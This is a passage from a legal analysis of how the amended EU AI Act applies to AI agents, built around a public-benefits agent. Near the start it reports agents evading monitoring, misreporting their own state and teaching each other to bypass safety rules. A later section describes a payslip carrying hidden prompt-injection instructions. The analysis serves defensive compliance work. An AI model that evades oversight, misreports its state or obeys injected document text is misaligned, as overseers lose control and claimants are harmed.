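More worryingly, according to the paper, an agent may evade oversight even when its instructions forbid this. Its training text contains examples of people avoiding supervision, and later training may have rewarded the model for getting past automated checks. The paper cites a survey by Kim and colleagues that found agents evading monitoring and misreporting their own state. In Shapira's study, one compromised agent taught others to bypass safety rules. The paper does not report how common this behaviour is in ordinary office software. But the precaution is easy for the provider of the benefits agent, who can leave out any tool that sends refusals or stops payments, so that only the official's own software can do either.

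Human reviewers are also unreliable. An official who has to approve 200 recommendations in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each. The paper cites Fink's warning that such a person can become a "liability sponge", who takes the blame for failures that nobody in that position could realistically prevent. Article 14 requires the provider to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, but a warning on the screen is unlikely to achieve much. The provider could test how well officials review recommendations by adding some deliberately wrong ones to a trial and counting how many they catch.

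### Testing an agent whose steps vary

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure against cyberattacks, and to perform consistently in all three respects throughout their life. Consistency is harder for agents built on language models because they may take different steps, and sometimes reach a different answer, each time they process the same claim. Small errors also add up. If each of ten steps is right 99% of the time and any error spoils the result, the agent gets about 90% of claims right.

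Providers cannot test every possible path. *AI Agents Under EU Law* notes that an agent with *k* tools and *n* steps can follow up to *kⁿ* paths. With eight tools and ten steps, that is more than a billion. This is an upper limit, because many of these paths make no sense and a provider can fix the order of some steps. For example, the provider of the benefits agent can require it to read the application before calculating the award.

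Article 9(8) requires providers to test a high-risk agent before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". Providers must therefore choose their measures and limits before they see the results. Because the thresholds are probabilistic, the agent does not have to behave identically in every run.

The firm might take 400 past claims, have experienced officials agree on the right answer to each, and run the agent twenty times on every claim. The 8,000 runs would show how often it wrongly recommends refusal, how often it gives different answers on the same facts, and whether it ever attempts a forbidden action. The firm should compare these results between groups of claimants and include difficult cases among the test claims, such as irregular earnings or a missing tenancy agreement.

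The repeated runs matter because two agents with the same average accuracy can fail in different ways. One agent might get the same 5% of claims wrong every time, perhaps because it misunderstands self-employment. Another might have a 5% chance of getting any claim wrong, so the result depends partly on luck. The first agent needs a correction to how it handles self-employment. The second might need fixed calculation rules, or a rule that sends a claim to an official whenever two runs disagree.

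Detecting rare failures takes many tests. If a dangerous action never occurs in 300 independent runs, the tester can be about 95% confident that its true rate is below 1%. For a city with 50,000 claims a year, a 1% rate would still mean 500 cases a year. Blocking the action outside the model is therefore better than relying on tests to prove that the model will never attempt it.

### Security outside the model

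The provider must protect a high-risk system against outsiders who try to change its behaviour. For example, a claimant could upload a payslip with hidden instructions for the agent to treat the income as verified. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, and any agent that reads documents from strangers is exposed to it.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* argues that an instruction such as "do not delete files" is not a security control, because the model may fail to follow it. The provider should enforce limits in the software that connects the agent to its tools. An agent that summarises emails should be able to read the inbox but not send or delete anything. The benefits agent likewise needs permission to read one claimant's tax record at a time, not to search the whole register or edit it. (The paper refers to Article 15(4), but the cybersecurity rule is in Article 15(5).)

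Least privilege does not prevent every harm. The survey by Kim and colleagues found that current defences do not stop an agent from doing harm with permissions it legitimately holds. For example, a benefits agent deceived by a false payslip could recommend the wrong award without any extra access.

The paper also describes a rule of thumb that Spain's data protection authority adopted in February 2026. Without human oversight, an agent should not combine untrusted input, access to sensitive data and autonomous action that affects people. The benefits agent already reads strangers' documents and confidential tax records, so by this rule an official should control any action that affects the claimant. The rule is data protection guidance, not a test under the AI Act, but it gives the provider a clear reason to keep that control.

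A new Article 42(3) applies to high-risk agents that also fall under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for connected products and software. If such an agent meets the conditions in that law, it is deemed to meet the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 too. An agent sold purely as a web service may fall outside that law. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law*, the general technical standards planned under the Cyber Resilience Act cover matters such as access control and encryption but not prompt injection. A provider that followed only those standards would therefore still have to manage the risk of the false payslip under Article 9.

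### The quality system and the missing standards

Article 17 requires providers to have a documented quality management system, meaning the procedures they use to design, test, change and monitor their products. The system must also cover data, incident reports, contact with authorities and who is accountable for what. For an agent, the procedure for changes probably matters most, because the provider must decide whether a new tool or model needs fresh tests before it reaches the deployer.

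An existing certificate will not cover everything Article 17 requires. BSI (2026), the British standards organisation, compared the article with ISO 9001 on quality and ISO/IEC 42001 on AI management. It found nothing in either standard that matches the duties on compliance strategy, reporting serious incidents or communicating with authorities. BSI has a commercial interest in new standards, but *AI Agents Under EU Law* identifies a more basic difference, which is that ISO/IEC 42001 deals with risks to the organisation, while Article 17 is concerned with risks to other people.

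The new European standard, EN 18286, was written to fill this gap. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), a notice from CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies responsible, announced its publication at the end of July. A published standard creates a presumption of compliance only after the European Commission checks that it accurately reflects the Act and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, as the Commission's *General FAQ* explains. The Commission cited EN 18286 through Implementing Decision 2026/2274, and the standard became applicable on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation.

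| Subject | Standard | Articles | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | 17 | Published and cited |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | 9 | No publication found |
| Data quality and bias | prEN 18284 and prEN 18283 | 10 | No publication found |
| Logs, transparency and oversight | prEN 18229-1 | 12–14 | No publication found |
| Accuracy and robustness | prEN 18229-2 | 15 | No publication found |
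| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | 15 | No publication found |

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted exceptional measures to have the key standards ready by the last quarter of 2026, including a small expert group to finish six of the most delayed drafts. EN 18286 deals with how the firm is organised, so a provider can follow it perfectly and still have no agreed benchmark for whether its agent is accurate enough or its logs detailed enough. On 27 November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called for more openness in how the standards are made (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

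The remaining standards may not answer the hardest questions about agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* expects them not to cover how agents delegate to each other, build up memory between sessions or find new tools while running. Most of the drafts were confidential when the paper came out in April, so it inferred much of their content from their official scope. Providers can comply without harmonised standards, but they must then justify their own methods. Waiting for the full set would leave them little time before December 2027.

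Smaller firms have lighter paperwork requirements. In July 2026, the European Union extended several concessions for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), which have fewer than 250 employees, to "small mid-caps", which have fewer than 750. Firms must also stay within financial limits to qualify for either category. Both groups may submit their technical documentation on a simplified form, which the Commission must produce and outside assessors must accept. Their quality systems may be proportionate to their size but must provide equally rigorous protection.

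SMEs may also simplify parts of the quality system, but only if they have no partner or linked enterprises. That can exclude a start-up in which a larger company holds a substantial stake. These concessions don't lower the requirements for the agent itself, so a benefits agent from a five-person firm must meet the same accuracy requirements as one from a multinational.

### Self-assessment and outside bodies

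Before release, the provider must show through a conformity assessment that the agent meets the requirements. The type of system determines who carries out the assessment (Article 43).

| High-risk agent | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Annex III, points 2 to 8, including public benefits | The provider |
| Biometrics (point 1), if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
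| Biometrics (point 1), if those standards are missing or only partly applied | A notified body |
| Products in Section A of Annex I | Whoever the product law requires, often a notified body |

The benefits firm therefore assesses its own agent. It checks its quality system against Article 17, compares the technical documentation with the requirements, and confirms that its development process and monitoring plan match that documentation. It then signs an EU declaration of conformity and adds the CE marking. No authority has to approve the agent first, so the assessment depends heavily on the provider testing it honestly. A careful city would ask to see the test results before signing a contract.

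If the rules applied today, the provider of a call-centre agent that infers anger from callers' voices could not choose self-assessment and would need a notified body to assess the system, because the standards for Articles 9 to 15 are missing. For some biometric systems used by police, migration or asylum authorities, a market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place. If one company develops both the agent and its model, the AI Office is generally responsible for any outside assessment that Article 43 requires, but the Commission must entrust the work to notified bodies.

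The provider must also register itself and the agent in the EU database before release (Article 49). Most entries are public, but those for law enforcement, migration and border control go into a restricted section. Providers of agents for critical infrastructure register them at national level instead.

### Monitoring and agents that drift

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on how the agent performs throughout its life, to check whether the agent still complies. Where relevant, this includes how the agent interacts with other AI systems. The provider needs a written plan, and the Commission must publish guidance with a template by 2 September 2027, only three months before the rules start to apply to Annex III systems.

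Monitoring is particularly important for agents whose behaviour changes after release, a change often called drift. *AI Agents Under EU Law* separates three situations. Using tools that the provider documented and tested is normal behaviour, while unplanned retraining may be a substantial modification. The hardest situation is when an agent develops behaviour that nobody planned, for instance by accumulating memories or combining its tools in unexpected ways.

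The paper proposes keeping dated copies of the agent's tools, memory and rules, comparing its behaviour with the results of the original assessment, and setting limits that trigger a review. The benefits firm could rerun its 400 test claims every month. Suppose the agent starts recommending refusal for 18% of real claims instead of 12%. If its answers to the test claims have also changed, the agent has changed; otherwise, the city may be receiving weaker applications.

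The paper concludes from the requirements for logs, oversight, accuracy, robustness and monitoring that high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot currently comply with the Act. It wrongly describes those requirements as already binding. They were not due to apply until August 2026, and the EU has since postponed them. They therefore do not currently prevent the sale of an agent with untraceable drift, although other laws still apply.

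The Act's text gives good support for the prediction that, in December 2027, a provider that cannot tell whether its agent has changed will not meet the requirements for high-risk systems. The clearest basis is Article 12, which requires logs that help identify situations that may result in a substantial modification. Such a provider does not have those logs. Article 15 also requires consistent performance, and Article 72 requires providers to evaluate continuing compliance.

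Providers can still build agents whose changes they can detect, and the Act does not require them to explain every change. They can also prevent much of the problem by using a fixed model and clearing the agent's memory after each claim. The agent's behaviour may still vary between runs, but it is much less likely to shift over time.

The paper is less consistent about what providers must achieve. A footnote says that the tools needed to demonstrate conformity for drift in multi-agent systems do not yet exist, which would seem to rule out all such systems in high-risk uses. Elsewhere, the paper says that providers may release a system before solving these problems if they have identified them, have described how they reduce them, and can detect when those measures fail. The second position is closer to the Act, which requires "appropriate" accuracy and acceptable remaining risk. Under that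 position, a provider could release a team of agents with narrow tasks and good records, but not one that it cannot meaningfully test.

### Reporting serious incidents

Providers must report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the country where they happened (Article 73). These include death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law intended to protect fundamental rights. For a benefits agent, the last category is the most likely.

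A single arithmetic error that an official corrects would not normally qualify. A pattern of refusing claimants because their documents are in a foreign language might qualify if it amounts to unlawful discrimination. The provider may be able to detect such a pattern only by comparing results across many claims.

The provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes a causal link between the agent and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may submit an incomplete first report. If the same company developed the agent and its model, the report generally goes to the AI Office, which passes it on to the national authority.

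Until it has informed the authorities, the provider may not alter the system during an investigation in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule is easy to break with a hosted agent, because an engineer's first instinct will be to correct the instructions and run the claim again. The benefits firm should first save the model version, instructions, memory and logs as they were when the incident happened. In the meantime, it can stop the agent and let officials handle the claims.

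## What deployers must do and who enforces the rules

The city that uses the benefits agent is its deployer. The city's duties are lighter than the provider's because it did not design the agent, but it still has some because only the city can decide who supervises the agent and which files the agent may read. A company that screens job applicants with an agent has most of the same duties.

The duties start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and the grace period for older systems covers deployers as well as providers.

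### Instructions, overseers and data

*Article 26* of the AI Act contains most of the deployer's duties. The first is to use the agent according to the provider's instructions. A deployer can easily breach this duty when the agent takes orders in ordinary language. If a recruiter tells a hiring agent to "prefer people without career breaks", the agent is still doing the job its provider intended, but in a way the provider may have warned against. If the order changes the agent's purpose, the employer may become the provider.

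The deployer must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It may organise its staff as it likes, but it must carry out the oversight measures the provider has indicated. If the instructions require an official to read every proposed refusal, the city cannot have officials read only one in ten.

This duty is stricter than the general rule on AI literacy in Article 4, because an overseer of a high-risk agent must actually be competent. Article 4, which the European Parliament and Council loosened in July 2026, requires providers and deployers to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

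Deployers must make sure that input data is relevant and sufficiently representative, to the extent that they control it. An agent often finds its own data. For example, a hiring agent might search the employer's shared drive and find a manager's private notes on past applicants. The employer gave the agent access to the drive, and that is best treated as control over the notes, even though nobody gave them to the agent directly. The employer has much less control if the agent searches public websites that the vendor selects.

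The new Article 4a lets deployers, like providers, use sensitive data to look for bias where strictly necessary. For example, an employer could check whether its agent rejects disabled applicants more often than others. Article 4a does not require deployers to run such checks, but their duty to monitor the agent gives them a reason to.

### One overseer and many agents

Article 26 does not limit how many agents one person may oversee or set a minimum time per decision. If a recruiter oversees eight agents and each assesses one application a minute, the recruiter must check 480 applications an hour, which leaves seven and a half seconds for each. At that pace, even a competent recruiter may have no real chance of noticing a mistake.

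The best legal argument against this arrangement rests on the word "support", which can reasonably include enough time and suitable tools. The provider's instructions may strengthen that argument, because they must describe effective oversight measures. An employer that multiplies its agents without adding reviewers is probably no longer carrying out those measures.

Speed also means that a shared error can quickly affect many applications. Suppose all eight agents run on the same model and an update makes them misread foreign degrees. If nobody notices for ten minutes, the error affects 80 applications. A stop button does not undo rejections the agents have already sent. The employer could hold rejections for a day before sending them, and limit the agents to the pace at which people can review their work. It could also count how often the recruiter disagrees with the agents. If there are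 no disagreements in 3,000 applications, the agents may be excellent, but it is more likely that nobody is checking their work.

The person overseeing the agents needs authority as much as time. A recruiter who must get a director's permission to pause the agents does not have the authority that Article 26 requires.

### Suspending the agent and keeping its logs

Deployers must monitor the agent. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. After a serious incident, they must immediately inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If they cannot reach the provider, they must follow the reporting rules that apply to providers. Banks and other regulated financial institutions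 meet the monitoring duty by complying with the governance rules in financial services law.

The duty to suspend covers only risks that arise when the deployer follows the instructions. If the risk comes from ignoring them, the deployer is already in breach and should stop that use anyway.

Before the city starts using the benefits agent, it should know which accounts and scheduled tasks to switch off if it suspends the agent, and how to stop any work the agent has passed to another agent.

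Deployers must keep any of the agent's logs they control for at least six months. A vendor that hosts the agent will usually hold most of the logs, so its customer may have very few. An employer should secure access to the logs in its contract with the vendor, since it will need them if a rejected candidate asks what happened.

### Assessing the effect on fundamental rights

Some deployers must assess how a high-risk agent may affect people's fundamental rights before they first use it. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, gives the amended Article 27. It covers three groups:

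- public bodies;
- private organisations that provide public services;
- anyone who uses an agent to assess people's creditworthiness, or to assess risk and set prices for their life or health insurance.

For the first two groups, the duty applies to every use listed in Annex III except critical infrastructure. It does not apply to systems that are high-risk only through product law.

Most private employers are therefore exempt from the assessment. A village council that uses an AI agent to hire one clerk must carry it out, while a supermarket chain that uses one to screen 50,000 applicants a year need not. This distinction is hard to justify by the number of people at risk, but it makes more sense for services such as housing benefit, where people cannot take their claim to another provider.

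The deployer must describe how, for how long and how often it will use the agent, who is likely to be affected and what harm they might suffer. It must also explain how people will oversee the agent and what it will do if the harm occurs, including how those affected can complain. In similar cases it may rely on an earlier assessment or on one the provider made. The provider of the benefits agent can describe typical errors but will not know how many of the city's claimants cannot read the letters.

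Deployers must update the assessment when any of these facts change, which may happen often with agents. For example, if the city lets the agent reopen old claims at night as well as process new ones, it changes how often it uses the agent and which people the agent affects.

The deployer then sends the results to the market surveillance authority on a template that the AI Office has to develop. Since July 2026, the deployer may refer to or copy in parts of its data protection impact assessment that already meet a requirement, but it still has to cover whatever that assessment leaves out.

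### Telling people and explaining decisions

Employers must inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. A separate rule, which covers job applicants, requires deployers to tell people when an Annex III system makes or helps make decisions about them. Public authorities must also register their use of high-risk systems, and may not use one that is missing from the EU database.

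Informing people is difficult when an agent seeks them out. A sourcing agent might examine 10,000 online profiles and give a recruiter 30 names. Taken literally, the rule requires the recruiter's firm to inform all 10,000 people, since the agent helped to decide that most of them would not be contacted. Article 26 does not specify when or how to inform them. A notice on the firm's website would be cheap, but hardly any of them would see it.

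Article 86 gives a person the right to an explanation from the deployer when it makes a decision about them based on the output of an Annex III system, except for critical infrastructure systems. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way, and they must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must clearly explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

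An employer could meet this standard by writing that the agent gave the application a low score because it found no experience with payroll software, and that a recruiter then read the CV and agreed. Writing only that "AI supported our process" would not be enough. The employer should take its facts from the logs, not from the agent's own account of its reasons.

The legislators did not postpone Article 86, but like the registration duty for exempt agents, it has no practical effect until December 2027.

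### How supervision is divided

Since July 2026, the AI Office has had sole responsibility for an AI system built on a general-purpose model if the same company, or the same corporate group, developed both. The amended Article 75 makes four exceptions to this rule:

- systems related to the regulated products in Annex I;
- critical infrastructure;
- systems that police forces, border authorities and financial institutions provide, as far as they come under the rule on financial supervision in Article 74(6);
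- the administration of justice.

The reference to financial supervision is clumsy because police forces do not normally provide financial services, but its purpose is clearer for banks. If a bank builds a credit-scoring agent on its own model, the national financial supervisor is responsible. The exception does not apply if the bank buys such an agent from the model's developer, because the bank is not the provider. In that case, the AI Office supervises the developer and the financial supervisor supervises the bank.

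The AI Office is also responsible for systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine designated under the Digital Services Act, regardless of who built the model. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that the Commission has designated ChatGPT as such a search engine.

National authorities supervise most of the rest. Each country's product safety bodies cover the products in Section A of Annex I. Data protection authorities, or equally independent bodies, cover systems used in policing, migration and the courts. The European Data Protection Supervisor supervises systems used by the EU's own institutions.

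The AI Office supervises a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the same group. Recital 31 of the Omnibus confirms that other deployers stay under national supervision. A national authority will therefore supervise the city and nearly every employer, whichever agent they buy.

### Two hiring agents

Suppose a model developer sells a hiring agent built on its own model. An independent vendor sells another agent that runs on the same model and ranks applicants the same way. One employer tries both.

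| | Developer's agent | Independent vendor's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who supervises the provider | AI Office | National authority |
| Who supervises the employer | National authority | National authority |
| Who receives the provider's incident reports | AI Office, which informs a national authority | National authority |
| How the supervisor learns about the model | It already supervises the developer | It may need help from the AI Office |

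If the developer's agent rejects older applicants unfairly, the fault may lie in the model, the agent's design or the employer's settings. The AI Office can investigate the model and the design, but the national authority has to investigate the employer. That authority can ask the AI Office to examine the provider, and the AI Office must say within four months whether it will act. If the agent stays in use during that time, it may keep rejecting applicants unfairly.

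For the vendor's agent, one national authority may be able to examine both firms if they are in the same country, but it may know little about the underlying model. If the authority has tried and failed to get the information it needs, the AI Office can enforce access and must send the authority whatever the Office considers relevant within 30 days.

The penalties also differ slightly. The AI Office may fine a provider for breaching any applicable provision, including those not listed in Article 99(4), such as the Article 73 duty to report serious incidents. If the independent vendor reports an incident late, the penalty depends on its Member State's rules.

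Having one body examine both a model and the agent built on it makes sense, because faults can pass from one to the other. But who supervises an agent depends on who owns the model, even though applicants face the same risk from either agent. The supervisor can also change when the software does not. If the developer buys the vendor, the AI Office takes over supervision of the vendor. The same may happen if the vendor offers its agent inside ChatGPT, since the rule covers systems "integrated into" a designated search engine. Article 75 does not explain how close that connection must be.

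Anyone can complain to the responsible authority. National equality bodies and other bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain documents through the market surveillance authority, and can ask it to test a high-risk system if the documents aren't enough. Authorities can see a provider's documentation and its training, validation and test data. They can demand source code only when they need it to assess compliance and other methods have failed. For systems it supervises, the AI Office can also inspect premises and order a firm to preserve records.

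### Overruling the provider's classification

A provider decides for itself whether its agent is high-risk, but an authority can overrule it. Under Article 80, if an authority has sufficient reason to doubt that an agent qualifies for the exemption for minor tasks, it evaluates the agent. Providers that rely on this exemption have to register in the EU database, where authorities can find agents to check.

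Suppose a vendor registers a tool as one that only copies applicants' details, and a complaint reveals that it also marks some applicants as "unreliable". The authority would find that the tool profiles people and give the vendor a deadline to meet the high-risk requirements. If the vendor misses the deadline, it faces a fine, and the authority can ban the tool or have it withdrawn from the national market. If neither another authority nor the Commission objects within three months, the ban or withdrawal counts as justified, and the other EU countries must also take appropriate steps.

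Article 80 requires authorities to base this evaluation on the conditions in Article 6(3) and the Commission's guidelines, so they could hardly ignore the guidelines here.

Article 80 is less helpful for general-purpose agents. Its title refers to any system the provider classifies as "non-high-risk in application of Annex III", but its first paragraph mentions only the exemption in Article 6(3). A provider that says its office agent has no use listed in Annex III is not relying on that exemption, so the authority would probably have to use Article 79. That article lets it examine any AI system that it has sufficient reason to consider a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and demand corrections within 15 working days at most. The database does not list such agents, so an authority is more likely to learn of them from a complaint.

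Under Article 80, a provider that misclassified its agent to avoid the rules faces a fine straight away, while other providers first get time to comply. This partly addresses the industry's worry about honest errors, although no provision expressly protects an honest provider from a fine for the period before the authority stepped in. When authorities set the amount of a fine, they must consider, among other factors, whether the provider acted intentionally or negligently.

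### Fines

The maximum fine for most breaches of the high-risk rules, by providers or deployers, is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The higher figure applies to large companies, and the lower one to small and medium-sized firms and small mid-caps.

| Firm | Annual turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large company | €4 billion | €120 million | €120 million |
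| Large company | €200 million | €6 million | €15 million |
| Small mid-cap | €120 million | €3.6 million | €3.6 million |
| Small firm | €8 million | €240,000 | €240,000 |

The second company risks 7.5% of its turnover, a much larger share than the first, because the fixed maximum is higher than the percentage-based one for any large firm with a turnover below €500 million. These are upper limits. When setting a fine, authorities must consider how many people were affected, how badly, and whether the firm cooperated.

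Supplying false or misleading information to an authority carries a lower maximum fine of €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. The small firm in the table would risk €80,000. The AI Office can also impose daily penalties on firms that defy its orders. The natural reading of the limit is 5% of average daily turnover, or about €548,000 a day for the €4 billion company.

In July 2026, the European Union added two duties to the list. The original provider must help a firm that takes over its role, and suppliers and providers must make written agreements.

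The list includes the deployer duties in Article 26 but omits two provisions that protect affected people, the fundamental rights assessment in Article 27 and the right to an explanation in Article 86. Member States must set penalties for every breach of the Act, so a bank that skips the assessment may still face a penalty, but the amount can vary by country. Member States also decide how far authorities may fine public bodies, so a city that leaves its benefits agent unsupervised might pay nothing in one country and a large sum in another.

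### Readiness in late 2026

The AI Office has started work, mostly on general-purpose models. Its powers over the providers of these models took effect on 2 August 2026. Enforcement of the bans and the transparency rules began the same day, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). The AI Office has opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and firms that build on other companies' models. It sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By late November the Commission had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk.

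The AI Office's safety staff is small. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*, a July news report, put the unit that evaluates the most advanced models at 36 people and reported that the AI Office had struggled to get access to some of those models. In May, five members of the European Parliament had warned the Commission that the AI Office's resources did not match its tasks. In October, Uuk relayed a figure of about 40 people in the AI safety unit. Both figures concern model safety, so they give little indication of how many people will examine hiring agents. Under the Omnibus, the AI Office should have adequate resources, but the EU's normal budget procedure will determine its funding.

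The rules of procedure are also incomplete. The European Union has adopted detailed rules for fining model providers, but the matching rules for AI systems were still a draft on 19 November, when the Future of Life Institute published its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, broadly supported the draft but wanted better protection for third parties who give the Commission information.

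National authorities seem further behind. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 Member States had named their single point of contact to the Commission, although the deadline was August 2025. The figure comes from a European Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. More countries may have done so since. The delay matters for agents because a national authority must go through that contact point to ask the AI Office to investigate a provider. The European Parliament and Council gave delays in setting up national authorities as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

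The national delay is the more serious problem for people assessed by agents, because national authorities will supervise almost every employer. These authorities have until December 2027 to find staff who can read an agent's logs and judge whether anyone was really overseeing it.

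## How Annex III can be changed

Authorities can enforce only the current list of high-risk uses in Annex III. Article 7 lets the Commission change the list without new legislation, but only within narrow limits. The European Union left Article 7 unchanged in July 2026, along with Article 112, which governs reviews of the list.

### Adding a use by delegated act

Under Article 7(1), the Commission may add or modify a use in Annex III if the systems meet two conditions. They must be intended for one of the eight areas already in the annex, and they must pose a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights at least as great as the risk from systems already listed. Because the article refers to "use-cases", the Commission would have to list something agents do, such as negotiating rent, rather than AI agents as a class.

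The Commission changes Annex III through a delegated act, following the procedure in Article 97. It consults experts from each Member State, adopts the act and notifies the Parliament and the Council. Either can block the act by objecting within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. The Commission holds this power for five years from 1 August 2024. The power then renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council opposes the extension, and either may revoke it at any time.

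It is not entirely clear whether the Commission can already use its Article 7 power to amend Annex III. For Annex III systems, the part of the Act containing Article 7 applies only from 2 December 2027. The legislators exempted the duty to issue guidelines from that delay, but not Article 7. Still, it would be odd to grant a five-year power in 2024 that the Commission could not use until the fourth year. The question matters little in practice, because adding a use to Annex III could not create obligations for any provider before December 2027 anyway.

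The grace period for older systems would have an odd effect on uses added later. If the Commission added a use in 2029, an agent on sale since October 2027 would, on the wording of Article 111(2), stay outside the rules until its design changed significantly. A competing agent released in 2028 would have to comply as soon as the new entry applied, unless the delegated act set its own transition period.

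### The criteria that matter most for agents

Article 7(2) lists eleven criteria that the Commission must take into account when it compares risks. One is how autonomously the system acts and whether a person can override it before harm occurs. Autonomy is not a criterion in Article 6, but it can help the Commission decide which uses belong in Annex III. The person has to have a real chance to override the system, and a user who learns of a bank transfer only after the money has gone does not have one.

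The Commission must also consider how easily somebody can correct or reverse the result, given the technical means available. If an agent deletes a folder that has a backup, the owner can restore it. But under the article, harm to health, safety or fundamental rights does not count as easily reversible. If a family loses its home because of an agent's mistake, the harm does not count as easily reversible even if a court later lets the family return.

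Recorded harm is another criterion. The evidence can include reports and documented allegations to national authorities, but providers have to report serious incidents only for high-risk systems. Harm from agents outside that class is the most relevant to extending the list, but it is therefore the least likely to reach an authority. The article partly offsets this by also counting "significant concerns" about likely harm.

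### Removing a use or changing the exemption

The Commission may remove a use from Annex III under Article 7(3) if the systems concerned no longer pose "any significant risks" and removal does not lower the overall level of protection under EU law. If banks asked it to remove credit scoring because financial supervisors already check their models, the Commission would have to show that no significant risk to borrowers remained, not just that two authorities do the same work.

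The Commission has separate powers over the exemption for minor tasks. Under Article 6(6), it may add conditions or modify the existing four if it has "concrete and reliable evidence" of systems that fall under Annex III but pose no significant risk. Under Article 6(7), it must delete a condition if similar evidence shows that deletion is necessary to maintain protection. None of these changes may reduce the overall level of protection.

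The Commission could use these powers to grant some of the requests about agents, but not all of them. If it had good evidence that interview-scheduling agents are harmless, it could add a condition that exempts them. It could not relax the rule that a system which profiles people is always high-risk. In Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended text, the powers cover only the subparagraph containing the four conditions, and the profiling rule is in the next subparagraph. The banks' request to limit that rule would therefore need legislation.

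Tightening a condition for agents alone would also be difficult. The power to modify conditions depends on evidence that some systems are harmless, which is a reason to widen the exemption. The power to tighten the exemption covers only deleting a condition, which would affect every system that relies on that condition.

### Yearly reviews and new areas

*Article 112*, on the European Commission's website, sets the timetable for reviews. Once a year, the Commission must assess whether the list of uses in Annex III needs amending. By 2 August 2028, and every four years after that, it must also evaluate whether to extend the eight areas or add new ones. The first of these evaluations is due only eight months after the Annex III duties start to apply, so the Commission will have little enforcement experience to draw on.

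The Commission can only propose adding an area, and the Parliament and the Council would have to adopt the change as ordinary legislation. They can also amend the list of uses this way whenever the Commission makes a proposal. The Commission therefore overstates the limit in its draft guidelines when it says that only delegated acts can modify the list. Legislation can also be quick. The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, and the legislators signed it less than eight months later.

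The first yearly review is the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), published on 20 May. The Commission proposed no changes to Annex III and did not discuss AI agents. Many Member States had told it that amendments were premature because the high-risk rules did not yet apply. In a public consultation with 547 responses, about a fifth of respondents suggested additions or extensions to the list. The Commission counted those who left the question blank as satisfied with the list, so the other four-fifths are weak evidence of support.

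The Commission also examined 3,791 incidents from an OECD database that draws mainly on media coverage. About 30% merited closer analysis, and a third of those, roughly 380, probably belonged to an Annex III area. A "considerable number" did not clearly match a listed use, and many of these involved political disinformation. The incidents ran from January 2024 to May 2025, so the review does not cover what agents have done since.

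In the European Commission's view, an addition to Annex III needs a demonstrable risk comparable to those already listed, and novelty or public concern is not enough. When one Member State wanted to add systems that help authorities grant driving or firearms licences, the Commission found "scant evidence" to justify this. It agreed only to monitor AI companions, mental-support chatbots and debt collection systems. It also promised to monitor the whole of point 5, on essential services, for harms that no listed use covers. The next yearly assessment is due in 2026.

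### Testing an addition: agents that pay and sign for consumers

Suppose somebody proposes to add "AI systems intended to make payments or conclude contracts on behalf of consumers" to Annex III. A typical example would be a household agent that buys groceries, books holidays, pays bills and switches electricity suppliers.

The proposal first has to fit one of the eight areas. The only plausible one is point 5, which covers access to and enjoyment of essential private and public services. None of its four current uses concerns making payments or signing contracts. However, DLA Piper notes that the Commission's draft counts payment services and bank accounts as essential private services. According to the law firm Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026), the draft also includes housing, electricity, water, telecommunications and transport.

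The heading of point 5 does not stretch to every agent that pays for something, though a supporter could argue that each one uses an essential service. When an agent buys shoes, the consumer already has access to a payment service, and nobody's enjoyment of it is in doubt. If paying were enough, almost any purchase would fall within point 5, and the word "essential" would exclude very little.

A narrower proposal fits much better. It would cover agents intended to conclude, switch or cancel a consumer's contracts for essential services, or to pay for those services. If such an agent cancels an electricity contract before the new one is in place, or fails to pay the rent, it directly affects the household's access to electricity or housing. The table applies the criteria in Article 7(2) to this version.

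| Criterion | The agent for essential services | Supports listing? |
|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose | It spends the user's money and commits the user to contracts | Yes |
| Actual or likely use | It could become common, but the Commission would need figures | Possibly |
| Data | Payment records can reveal illness or religion | Yes |
| Autonomy and override | It may act before the user sees the contract | Yes, unless the user approves each step |
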